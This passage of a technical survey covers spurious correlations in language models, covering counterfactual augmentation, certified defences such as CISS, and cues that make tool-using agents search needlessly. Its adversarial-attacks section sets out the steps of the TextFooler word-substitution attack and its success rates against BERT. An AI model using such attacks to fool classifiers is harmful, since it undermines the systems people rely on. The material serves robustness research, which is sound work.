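- kept the words whose best pair had a similarity score above 0.95.

For the IMDB reviews, this selected 32 words, and people judged 27 of them decisive. In the Kindle book reviews, "free" was a spurious sign of a negative review. Changing "boring" to "interesting" in "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" puts "free" in a positive text. After training on such edits, the weight on "free" moved from −1.41 to −0.92, so the classifier still used the word, but less.

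The next table gives accuracy on original texts and on versions edited by people, with the original score first.

| Training data | IMDB reviews (%) | IMDB sentences (%) | Kindle sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 81.6 / 61.5 | 71.1 / 60.5 | 88.8 / 51.4 |
| With antonyms for words found automatically | 74.2 / 74.4 | 68.5 / 66.0 | 86.6 / 62.4 |
| With antonyms for words chosen by people | 77.3 / 85.7 | 68.5 / 72.6 | 75.2 / 72.0 |
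| With human edits | 81.8 / 86.9 | 70.5 / 76.2 | Not available |

The classifier trained on original texts was 10.6 to 37.4 points less accurate on the edited versions. Fully automatic edits recovered 5.5 to 12.9 points. Recovering 12 to 24 points required people to go through the vocabulary and select 264 to 285 words. The antonyms also reduced accuracy on original texts, by as much as 13.6 points for the Kindle sentences.

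Swapping one word to change a text's label can leave the new label wrong. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "A interesting and important film", where replacing only "interesting" makes the film boring and important. The method therefore searches for groups of up to three words that together most affect the prediction, and replaces the whole group.

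More edits are not always better. In *CREST* (2023), adding valid machine-written edits equal to 4% of the IMDB data improved accuracy in every new domain tested. When the added edits equaled 85% of the data, accuracy in new domains had begun to fall.

### Edits derived from the causal graph

An analyst who knows the cue can avoid the problem of incomplete edits by changing the cue and keeping the label. Because the film-review graph has no arrow from site to verdict, a review rewritten as if its author had posted it on the other site should keep its label. If every review appears in both versions, both sites have the same share of positive reviews. The opinions keep their usual association with the label, so the classifier can still learn from all of them.

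*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) develops this kind of augmentation, using the causal structure of additional data recorded with the texts. One experiment deliberately corrupted the edits to test how good they need to be. The augmented classifiers beat the baselines on data where cue and label were unrelated, even with substantial corruption and a strong association between the two in training. The paper also warns that augmentation without a sound basis can make a model worse, and lists an incorrect causal graph and poor counterfactuals as risks.

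Workers can edit a text to reverse its label without knowing which cues are spurious, but they must recognize the content that determines the label. An analyst must identify a spurious cue before changing it. At test time, a model can also average its predictions over edits that change a cue, without being trained on them.

### Replacing events with symbols

A language model may have learned its spurious correlations in pretraining, from text that nobody can edit afterwards. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, try to remove such correlations during fine-tuning on reasoning problems. In their causal graph, the prompt X has two causes: the events it mentions, which are the cue Z, and its logical structure S. Only the structure determines the answer:

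Z → X ← S → Y.

A model may associate lung cancer with smoking even when a problem states a different relation between them. Gui and Ji trace this bias to the prompt X being a collider, which makes Z and S dependent given X. But the graph alone does not bias the answer, because the events Z enter their formula for P(Y | X) only through P(Z = z | X, S = s), which sums to 1 over z and drops out. The bias also requires that some events occurred with certain answers unusually often in pretraining, and that the model uses this association instead of working out the structure.

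Their method, Causality-Aware Post-Training (CAPT), has three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, guided by two or three worked examples, replaces each event in a problem with a placeholder. "Husbands set the alarm" might become "symbol 1 = 1".
2. A program assigns a random capital letter to each placeholder, so that no letter becomes associated with an answer.
3. The model is fine-tuned on the rewritten problems, and every test problem goes through the same conversion.

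They applied this to Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, using two sets of yes-or-no questions. PrOntoQA tests logical deduction, and CLadder tests causal inference from a described graph. Each set has three versions, one with familiar events, one with events swapped to make unlikely statements, and one with random strings for names. The table gives accuracy on the versions in that order for models trained to write out their reasoning.

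| Training | PrOntoQA (%) | CLadder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, ordinary | 99.5 / 70.8 / 79.0 | 68.0 / 68.9 / 62.7 |
| 100 examples, CAPT | 87.5 / 82.5 / 81.0 | 76.0 / 78.0 / 69.4 |
| 90% of the data, ordinary | 100 / 74.0 / 83.8 | 95.4 / 95.7 / 88.1 |
| 90% of the data, CAPT | 99.5 / 93.0 / 96.8 | 93.1 / 94.6 / 88.6 |

The PrOntoQA results support the diagnosis. After ordinary training on most of the data, swapping the events lowered accuracy by 26 points, but with symbols the drop was only 6.5 points. With 100 examples, CAPT also reduced the drop, although its accuracy on familiar events was 12 points lower than after ordinary training. Gui and Ji say the loss on familiar events is consistently within 3 points, but this is true only for the larger training set.

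On CLadder, ordinary training left no gap between familiar and swapped events, so removing a bias towards familiar combinations cannot explain why CAPT did better with 100 examples. Its shorter, more uniform problems may be easier to learn from. With 90% of the data, CAPT had almost no advantage on CLadder and was slightly worse on two of the three versions.

CAPT also depends on the events being irrelevant to the answer. It suits puzzles that state all their premises, but a film review with its content replaced by letters would no longer express an opinion. In ordinary NLI, a model has to know that someone who is asleep is not running, and symbols would replace the words it needs.

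## Adversarial attacks as manipulation of non-causal features

One causal explanation is that adversarial attacks succeed by exploiting spurious correlations, the same kind of weakness that makes models fail after a domain shift.

### How synonym substitution works

In the most studied attack on text classifiers, a program replaces words with near-synonyms until the predicted label changes. A widely used version, TextFooler, comes from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) sets out its steps:

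1. Remove each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. A larger fall means a more important word.
2. For each important word, list replacements with similar word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model.
3. Replace words in order of importance until the prediction changes.

TextFooler needs the model's output probabilities but not its internal weights. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports that TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 92.1% to 10.3%.

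### When an altered text is a valid attack

An attack shows an error only if the correct label has stayed the same. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, define a successful adversarial example as an altered text that fools the model and meets whichever of four constraints the situation calls for:

- it keeps the meaning of the original;
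- it introduces no grammatical errors;
- it stays close to the original in spelling;
- it does not look altered to a reader.

The first constraint usually keeps the correct label the same, but not always. If the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits made by TextFooler and an older attack, GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", the average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative, which fits the edited text. Earlier evaluations had often asked only whether the two texts were similar, and people may say yes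 when just a few words differ.

They then made TextFooler stricter by raising the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, requiring the original and altered sentences to have a similarity of at least 0.98, and adding a grammar checker. The table shows how often each version made BERT misclassify the text.

| Dataset | Original success (%) | Stricter success (%) | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter |
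|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | Not rated | Not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | Not rated | Not rated |

Most of the original successes therefore depended on loose constraints. The word-similarity threshold mattered most, and without it the attack's success rate on IMDB returned to 87.1%. However, the results under stricter constraints may understate BERT's vulnerability, because a high similarity threshold can also exclude good synonyms, and an attacker may paraphrase whole sentences instead.

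Success rates are hard to compare across attacks. TextFooler's reported results were better than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both, GeneticAttack's search was slightly more successful. In *AdvExpander* (2020), people labeled only 71.5% of TextFooler's altered question pairs correctly, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

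### The confounder account

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) offers a causal explanation of the attacks that remain. In its example, professional film reviewers use more jargon and give harsher verdicts. A model trained on their reviews learns to treat jargon as a sign of a negative verdict, so an attacker can change the model's prediction for a favourable review by adding jargon.

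Let U be the common cause, here the kind of reviewer, and C the content of the text. The graph is

X → C → Y, with U → X and U → Y.

An ordinary classifier learns

P(Y | X = x) = Σ_u P(Y | C = c(x), U = u) · P(U = u | X = x).

The jargon enters through the last factor, because it makes a professional author more likely. Zhao and colleagues want the classifier to learn the effect of setting the text from outside:

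P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_u P(Y | C = c(x), U = u) · P(U = u).

Now each kind of reviewer has the same weight whatever the wording. If two texts have the same content, they get the same prediction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all reviewers are professionals. Jargon appears in 80% of their reviews and 20% of amateurs' reviews, and content does not depend on who is writing. For a mildly favourable text, professionals give a positive verdict 30% of the time and amateurs 90%. The ordinary classifier puts the probability of a positive verdict at 78% without jargon (0.2 · 0.3 + 0.8 · 0.9) and 42% with it (0.8 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.9), so adding jargon changes its answer. The second formula gives 60% in both cases.

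The formula applies only when the text causes the label, as it does when annotators read a review and label it. If the label is instead an opinion the reviewer held before writing, P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y) for every text x, so a classifier that learned this distribution would make the same prediction for every review.

### Smoothing and the certificate

To put the idea into practice, Zhao and colleagues use *randomized smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Since nobody can add a small random number to a word, they add the noise to an internal representation of the text. Their method, CISS (Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing), works as follows:

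1. A small network, the encoder, turns the text x into a list of numbers s(x).
2. A technique called interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for each number across all allowed substitutions. These limits give R̂, the furthest the whole representation could move.
3. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to s(x) and has BERT classify the result. It does this 50 times to choose a label, then 30,000 times to estimate how often BERT gives that label.
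4. It computes p, a lower confidence limit for that share, and certifies the label if p is above one half and R̂ ≤ σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 1 and p = 0.99, for example, the label will not change as long as no substitution can move the representation by more than 2.33. Training adds a penalty when R̂ is too large for the certificate, which pushes the encoder to represent a text and its allowed variants almost identically.

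A certificate guarantees, with at least 99.9% confidence, that the smoothed classifier gives the same label for every combination of substitutions from a fixed table, however many words change. It does not cover replacements outside the table, or added and deleted words. It also does not guarantee that the substitutions preserve the correct label. The table is built from similarities between word vectors, and if swapping two words in it reversed the correct label, the certificate would guarantee that the classifier's label stayed the same when it should have changed.

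*Certified accuracy* is the share of test texts that a classifier labels correctly and with a certificate. The table compares it with accuracy under ASCC, an attack that searches the same set of substitutions. SAFER is an earlier smoothing method that randomly replaces words in the text itself.

| Method | Yelp, certified (%) | IMDB, certified (%) | Yelp, under attack (%) | IMDB, under attack (%) |
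|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISS | 90.58 | 76.45 | 91.72 | 78.29 |
| SAFER | 80.63 | 69.20 | 80.63 | 69.20 |
| Interval bounds alone | 83.81 | 68.60 | 84.45 | 74.80 |
| BERT without a defence | None | None | 50.09 | 5.68 |

CISS was about 7 points ahead of the next best method in certified accuracy on both datasets. Zhao and colleagues also tested attacks that combined word substitution with changes absent from the model's training. When the attack also repeated and deleted words, CISS scored 83.1% on Yelp, 7.8 points above the runner-up, and 74.3% on IMDB. The certificate does not cover those extra changes, so these scores apply only to the attacks tested.

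### Results in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly pursued robustness without a causal graph. Bouri and Saoud train a model so that small changes to its numerical inputs change its output only slightly. Their BERT model scored 90.6% on IMDB under TextFooler, compared with 84.4% for the best earlier defence they list. SAFER scored 9.5%, although its certified accuracy was 69.2% in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. These results are compatible because TextFooler selects replacements in another way and SAFER's certificate applied to a different replacement table.

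Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend the approach by also limiting how quickly the model's sensitivity changes. They claim up to 23.4 points more certified accuracy than the 2025 method, but their results table reports accuracy under particular attacks, which is not certified accuracy. The gain itself is also doubtful, because the two papers may measure accuracy over different sets of texts. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud count only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. On the topic-classification task with the largest gain, those were just 63.3% of the texts, so the reported 90.7% accuracy under attack amounts to about 57% of all texts. The 67.3% they quote for the 2025 method matches the earlier paper, which describes a random sample of test texts and mentions no such restriction. If that figure covers all texts, the new method is less accurate on this task,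 and the same correction would reverse all 12 comparisons between the two methods.

Certificates for large language models cover much smaller changes. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shortens each text to its most important words, replaces some of these with synonyms in 1,000 different ways, discards variants whose meaning seems to have drifted, and takes a vote over GPT-3.5's predictions for the rest. It reports certificates that cover changes to an average of 1.58 words in SST-2 film reviews and 3.51 words in news articles. The guarantee is questionable because the proof assumes that two texts receive the same replacements whenever they agree on the words left in place. But the replacements are synonyms of the words taken out, which an attacker may have changed.

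Wang and colleagues also tested their defence on Vicuna, an openly available model. TextBugger, an attack that changes words and individual characters, still succeeded on 41.3% of the film reviews and 29.8% of the news articles.

Even recent defences are usually tested against old attacks. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses three attacks from 2018 to 2020 and explains that the standard toolkit has limited support for newer ones. High scores against these attacks may overstate how well a defence would work against an attacker who knows about it.

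### Whether the confounder does any work

Zhao and colleagues assume the confounder exists but never measure it. The second formula requires P(U), the real distribution of reviewers, and P(Y | C, U), and estimating the latter requires knowing who wrote each training text. CISS replaces both with random Gaussian noise. That noise is independent of the text and the label, so averaging over it does not average over professionals and amateurs.

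The training objective doesn't remove the association either. BERT still learns from ordinary text-label pairs and gains accuracy from any cue that the encoder preserves. The penalty weakens the influence of words in the substitution table, whether or not a confounder connects them with the label. If the name of site A is not in the table, a film-review classifier can rely on it completely and still be certified on every review.

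The proof of the CISS certificate relies only on the limit on how far the representation can move and a known property of Gaussian noise, so it would hold even if the causal graph were wrong. SAFER and the methods from 2025 and 2026 also improve robustness to some attacks without using the graph. The success of CISS is therefore evidence that smoothing works, but very little evidence that confounding makes models vulnerable.

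To test the causal claim directly, researchers could train one classifier on reviews in which jargon is correlated with negative verdicts and another on reviews in which they had inserted jargon at random. If the confounder account is right, adding jargon should fool the first classifier far more often than the second. They could then compare CISS with an adjustment that uses the recorded reviewer type.

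### Predictive features and unstable models

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which Zhao and colleagues cite, gives a related explanation that doesn't require a confounder. A feature f(X) is useful if it is positively correlated with the label Y in ordinary data. This means that the average of Y · f(X) is positive when labels are coded as 1 and −1 and the feature is centred on zero. A useful feature is non-robust if an adversary's small changes to the input can make that average zero or negative. Training a model only for accuracy doesn't discourage it from using such features.

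The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used images. The researchers altered pictures slightly so that a classifier mistook them for another class, then labeled each picture with that class. To a person, the training set looked wrongly labeled. Yet a new classifier trained on it did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labeled pictures, so the alterations must have contained features that predict the class.

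In text, a non-causal feature could be an effect of the label. For example, reviewers might use more exclamation marks because they are pleased. No confounder or selection effect produces this association, so it isn't spurious in the statistical sense, and adjusting for the kind of reviewer would not remove it. An attacker can still add exclamation marks to a negative review without changing the review's verdict.

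A third explanation needs no association in the data at all. A model may simply be too sensitive in places, so that some small changes have large effects. The bound that Bouri and colleagues use expresses this idea. Let δ_j be the change in the j-th input number. Then

|change in output| ≤ Σ_j M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j Σ_k T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|,

where M_j is the steepest slope of the output with respect to that number, and T_jk limits how fast the slopes change. Neither the label nor any cue appears in the formula.

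Small effects can also add up. Suppose a classifier gives a long review a 90% probability of being positive (a log-odds of 2.20). If an attacker finds 60 words whose replacements each lower the log-odds by 0.05, replacing them all lowers the log-odds to −0.80 and the probability to 31%. The first replacement lowers the probability by less than half a percentage point, far below the 3-point threshold that UNMASK used for reliance on a cue. All 60 effects could be accidents of training that would differ in another run.

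These explanations predict different things about the same attack. Morris and colleagues give an example in which BERT's label for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed from negative to positive when "film" became "films". If BERT learned to associate "films" with positive labels, the word should be more common in positive training texts, at least in similar contexts, and other models trained on the same data should tend to make the same error. If BERT is merely unstable, neither needs to be true. Zhao and colleagues report no such comparison, and different attacks may well succeed for different reasons.

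### Removing biased examples can lower robustness

*We Need to Talk About Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Sachdeva, 2021), a master's thesis at Arizona State University, found that one method of removing spurious correlations from training data made attacks easier. If attacks mainly exploited those correlations, removing them should make attacks harder. The method, AFLite, removes training examples whose labels are too easy to predict. Sachdeva applied it to SNLI, which left about 92,000 pairs, and compared BERT models trained on different sets.

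The table's first result is average accuracy on test pairs altered in six preset ways, including synonym replacement and swapped characters. The second is the average number of queries that BAE needed before it first succeeded. BAE is an attack that uses BERT to propose replacement words.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on altered pairs (%) | Queries before success |
|---|---|---|
| 92,000 kept by the filter | 64.24 | 9.05 |
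| 92,000 chosen at random | 75.21 | 12.72 |
| All of SNLI | 79.69 | 12.64 |

On tests from other sources, including HANS, RoBERTa models trained on the filtered data did better than those trained on either alternative. Sachdeva suggests that the discarded examples contained many near-duplicates, which had taught the models that small changes in wording rarely matter.

The first column may mostly reflect a general loss of accuracy. On unaltered test pairs that the filter had kept, a model trained on 90,000 filtered examples scored 68.1%. A model trained on the same examples plus 90,000 that the filter had removed scored 85.9%. That 17.8-point gap is larger than the 11-point gap between the first two rows of the table. A less accurate model may also be less confident in its correct answers, so the attack would need fewer queries.

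Some of the attacks may also have been invalid. In one of Sachdeva's illustrations of BAE, the premise describes two men working on a roof. The attack changes "Two men" to "Two boys" in the premise, but the hypothesis still mentions "Two men". A model that stops answering "entailment" is responding to a real difference, but the test counts this as a failure. Training that makes a model more sensitive to the premise could therefore lower its measured robustness.

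The thesis shows that deleting examples can do harm, but not that weakening correlations does. Filtering removes variety along with the bias, and it can create new correlations. Sachdeva's remedy was to turn the discarded examples into adversarial ones and train on them, which he reports improved robustness without reducing performance on the other tests. Reweighting the data, or editing the cue while keeping the label, would also keep most of the examples, but Sachdeva did not test how either affects attacks.

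### From domain shift to an opponent

A fall in accuracy after a domain shift can reveal a way to attack a model. If the fall comes from reliance on a cue, and an attacker can change that cue without changing the correct label, at least some attacks will succeed. For example, an attacker could change the name of a website in a review, but couldn't change the formatting of a hospital's records without access to them.

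High accuracy after a shift does not guarantee high accuracy under attack. If a shift changes only the association between label and cue, accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, but an attacker can push it lower. Suppose a classifier labels 70% of positive reviews correctly on each of two sites, A and B, and would still do so if the reviews were swapped between sites. An attacker who can choose the site name for each review succeeds if either name produces an error. If the classifier fails on different reviews with each name, 30% fail with A and another 30% with B, so its accuracy on positive reviews drops to 40%. With a stronger cue, as in the earlier film-review example, it can drop to zero.

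Counterfactual invariance to the site name would prevent this attack, but passing a test for its observable signature would not be enough. An attacker could still change anything else in the text, even if the model were fully invariant to the site name.

A classifier certified as robust to every synonym substitution in its table can still lose accuracy when fans move from site A to site B, because that shift does not come from substituting synonyms.

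## Language models whose training data cannot be inspected

Most of the diagnoses described so far used training data in which someone could count cues and labels. Companies often keep the training text of their language models private, so an outside analyst can't measure how often a cue occurred with a label. The analyst also has no records of how the text was collected, so the causal graph remains an assumption. The cue may also have entered at any of several stages. Pretraining text may link surnames with birthplaces, training on human feedback may reward agreement with the user, and the prompt itself can contain a cue, such as the user's opinion.

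### What edits reveal about unseen data

The analyst can still edit a text and compare the model's outputs. Under the log-odds rule, moving a film review from site B to site A raises the log-odds of a positive label by λ(A) − λ(B). This difference is the logarithm of the odds ratio between cue and label in the training data. For the 95% cue, it is 5.89, an odds ratio of 361. UNMASK gets its odds ratios by counting training examples, but here the analyst can calculate the ratio from the model's outputs.

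Real models follow the rule only approximately, and a general-purpose model may never have been trained on a dataset for the task. The shift still measures the model's reliance on the cue, but it may not match any association in the data.

### Averaging predictions over edited texts

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton and colleagues use edits to correct a model's predictions without retraining it. An editor, which can be a simple program or another language model, produces one version of the text for each value of the cue. If p(x) is the model's probability that Y = 1 for text x, the corrected prediction is

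f(x) = Σ_z w_z(x) · p(x(z)),

where the weights w_z(x) add up to 1. Two texts that differ only in the cue lead to the same set of versions. They therefore get the same prediction, as long as the weights don't depend on the cue's original value.

The best weights are the probabilities of each cue value given the content, P(Z = z | X_free), in the training data. With these weights, the average reduces to the prediction from content alone:

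Σ_z P(Z = z | X_free) · P(Y = 1 | X_free, Z = z) = P(Y = 1 | X_free).

If a film review's content makes it 82% likely to be positive, the model with the 95% cue gives the site A version a 98.8% probability of being positive and the site B version 19.1%. In training, 78.6% of reviews with such content came from site A, and the average of the two predictions, weighted by each site's share, is again 82%.

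An analyst without the training data doesn't know that 78.6%. If she weights both versions equally, she gets 59% for this review and 41% for one with equally clear hostile content. The favourable review still ranks higher, but the probabilities are too close to 50%. This holds for any fixed weights. Let c be the log-odds from the content alone, and let σ convert log-odds to a probability. Then

f(x) = Σ_z w_z · σ(c + λ(z)).

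Every term rises with c, so the average ranks texts exactly as their content would. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) depends only on this ranking, so fixed weights achieve the same AUROC as the best weights, but they do not preserve calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

Poor calibration can also move the boundary between the labels. In the mathematics task that Matton and colleagues used, two of the three closing sentences, the favourable opinion and the statement of uncertainty, were signs of a correct solution. Averaging the predictions for the three versions equally therefore gives a probability of at least 50% to any solution whose content alone makes it about 14% likely to be correct. This ranks solutions well but labels far too many of them correct. Using only the version with the statement of uncertainty causes the same problem.

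### Estimating the weights and checking them

A language model also assigns a probability to the text itself, by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. Matton and colleagues' second method weights each version by its share of the total probability across versions. A model that has learned the film-review data should assign a higher probability to a favourable review when it names site A. This link between site A and favourable reviews is the information the analyst lacks.

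These weights are the best ones if the model's text probabilities match the training distribution and the versions differ in probability only because of the cue. A clumsy edit violates the second condition, since clumsy wording is improbable whatever the cue. Matton and colleagues therefore apply three checks to a batch of unlabeled texts, and use equal weights if any check fails:

- Strength: between the two cue values that affect the prediction most differently, the average change in log-odds must be at least 0.5. Below that, equal weights are off by less than 0.5 in log-odds and keep the right ranking, so estimating the weights has little to offer.
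- Collapse: no cue value may have a median weight above 0.8. A higher figure may mean that the editor writes more natural text for that value.
- Alignment: texts whose content points to label 1 should give more weight to the cue value that raises the prediction of label 1. The rank correlation between this weight and the average log-odds across versions must be at least 0.5.

The thresholds were fixed before the checks were run. None of the checks directly tests the log-odds rule, although the same outputs could be used to test it. The rule would not hold if the same edit shifted the log-odds by very different amounts in different texts, but the strength check could miss this variation because it uses only the average.

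### Results for mathematics and biographies

Matton and colleagues tested six fine-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, as well as the same open-weight models in their released form. They used a fixed rule to replace the opinion sentences and Claude Opus to change the gender in the biographies. In the reversed test set for mathematics, 1,235 of the 1,300 correct solutions ended with the opinion that the solution was incorrect.

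The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the six models. Fine-tuning used either the whole text and its label or the label alone.

| Fine-tuning | Task | Unedited text | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Weights chosen by the checks | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and label | Mathematics | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Text and label | Biographies | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
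| Label alone | Mathematics | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Label alone | Biographies | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.814 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| None | Mathematics | 0.113 | 0.609 | 0.621 | 0.609 | Not applicable |
| None | Biographies | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.793 | 0.792 | Not applicable |

Estimated weights worked best after fine-tuning on the whole text, which teaches a model how probable each text is. After fine-tuning on labels alone, they did worse than equal weights, and the checks always selected equal weights. In the first row, the estimated weights beat balanced training. Matton and colleagues suggest that the weights carry information about the label, because a model trained on the planted association assigns a higher probability to a favourable opinion after a solution that looks correct.

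The gains in AUROC overstate how much the decisions improved. In the first row, equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.700 but labeled only 51.9% of solutions correctly, as one would expect if the decision boundary had moved.

In the last two rows, the experimenters chose the opinions and the genders but had not trained the models to use them. The rise from 0.113 to 0.609 shows that the released models followed the user's stated opinion heavily. But on that test set, following the opinion lowered AUROC as much as possible. When the opinion was unrelated to correctness, AUROC rose only from 0.549 to 0.609, and when opinion and correctness usually agreed, it fell from 0.948 to 0.609. An AUROC of 0.609 is also poor for a grader, because removing a cue does not make a model better at mathematics.

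To use the method, the analyst must know the cue and all its values. Estimating the weights also requires the model's token probabilities, which a company may not provide. Matton and colleagues tested no model with more than 12 billion parameters.

### Out-of-context prompting

*Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2024) describes an earlier method, out-of-context prompting, in which the model edits the text itself. The model rewrites the text to hide the cue, rewrites it again to insert a cue value drawn at random, and then makes a prediction. It repeats these steps several times and takes a majority vote of the predictions.

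Cotta and Maddison consider counterfactual invariance mostly unattainable at test time, even with edited texts. They aim instead for what they call stratified invariance, a condition on a population of texts. To achieve it, they prompt the model to preserve an additional variable when it rewrites a text. For anti-causal data, that variable is the label the model predicted for the original text. They report state-of-the-art fairness and robustness across model families, with little loss of predictive performance.

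Matton and colleagues compared the two methods on models without fine-tuning, using three rounds of out-of-context prompting and averaging the probabilities. Out-of-context prompting scored 0.552 on mathematics and 0.777 on the biographies, against 0.609 and 0.792 for equal weights. Equal weights used exact edits for mathematics and Claude Opus's edits for the biographies, whereas out-of-context prompting relied on rewrites by models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the method from that of the editor. Preserving the predicted label may also reintroduce the cue, because if the model predicted "correct" because the user said so, the rewriting prompt passes that influence on.

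### Training reward models on better and worse answers

A developer can try to remove a cue's influence earlier, when training the reward model. The penalties in *Beyond Reward Hacking* require her to identify the cue first. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes Crome, a method for cues that nobody has identified.

Their causal graph divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as factual accuracy, and spurious ones, such as length. The true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. They assume that this dependence would stay the same with different raters or a different source of answers, while the associations with spurious attributes might change. The method has four steps:

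1. A language model lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer to the question.
2. It rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of these attributes. The training data record the better version as preferred.
3. The developers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie, because neither answer is relevant.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

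If R(x) is the reward for answer x, the model's probability that people prefer x₁ to x₂ is

P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = σ(R(x₁) − R(x₂)).

Training pushes this probability towards 1 when x₁ is the better version and towards 0.5 for a tie.

The ties are needed because a rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. Labeling the same two answers as tied under an unrelated question should train the reward model not to reward length alone. But the ties constrain the model only when both answers are off topic. It could still satisfy all the training labels by rewarding length in relevant answers and ignoring it in irrelevant ones.

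Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. These gains don't show which cues the reward model stopped using. The more relevant finding is that Crome was also more robust on reWordBench, which changes the inputs while preserving their meaning. An analyst who suspected a particular cue could test the finished reward model for it with a double rewrite, as in RATE.

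### Planted cues in tool-using agents

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, can teach it to associate a cue with an action as well as with an answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. In each run, they added one cue, such as a label resembling a web-index entry, to all the factual questions.

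They then gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the cue. The table shows how much the cue raised the rate of search calls, which these problems don't need.

| Cue planted in the factual questions | DeepMath (points) | GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | +19.9 | +39.2 |
| Instruction to put the final answer in answer tags | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| Tag reading "reference" | +7.7 | +20.1 |

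A developer who checked only the agent's final answers could miss this behaviour. On GSM8K, the web-index label raised the share of problems on which the agent searched from 0.9% to 40.1%, but accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it.

Yang and colleagues found no comparable effect when they planted code-like cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, in the mathematics problems and looked for needless Python calls on factual questions. The largest increase was 5.2 points, and an agent trained without that cue showed a similar increase of 4.1 points. Their explanation is that an agent associates a cue with a tool only after it has learned to use that tool well. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed between 45% and 50%.

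Yang and colleagues swapped the cues to separate the effect of the agent's competence with a tool from the effect of the cue's meaning. Code-like cues in the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, although the agent had learned to search. Competence was therefore not enough to cause needless tool use, and the cue also had to suggest the tool. It remains uncertain whether competence is necessary, because the evidence comes from only two tools, one of which the agent learned to use. The study also trained a single model, with one run per condition.

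The effect also depended on how consistently the cue, the answer-tag instruction, appeared with factual questions. When at least 80% of the examples with the cue were factual, the cue raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 to 21.7 points. At 70% or less, the increase was at most 2.1 points. The log-odds rule predicts a smaller decline in the cue's weight, from 1.39 at 80% to 0.85 at 70%. The sharp drop may be chance variation in single runs, or it may occur because reinforcement learning maximizes reward, which does not require reproducing the training probabilities.

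Yang and colleagues removed the behaviour without naming the cue. They had GPT-5 Nano judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. After this training, the cues raised searches by no more than 0.3 points, and accuracy did not fall. The method works when a judge can tell from the question which tool is needed.

### Cues in an agent's memory

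Some agents store notes from earlier tasks and retrieve them later, so cues can also enter the prompt through these notes. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of an agent doing household chores. When the task is to heat something, the agent retrieves notes that mention a microwave, and "go to the microwave" is also the right action. The task type is a common cause of both, and the agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever a note mentions one. Storage can also introduce selection bias if two otherwise unrelated factors affect whether the agent keeps a note.

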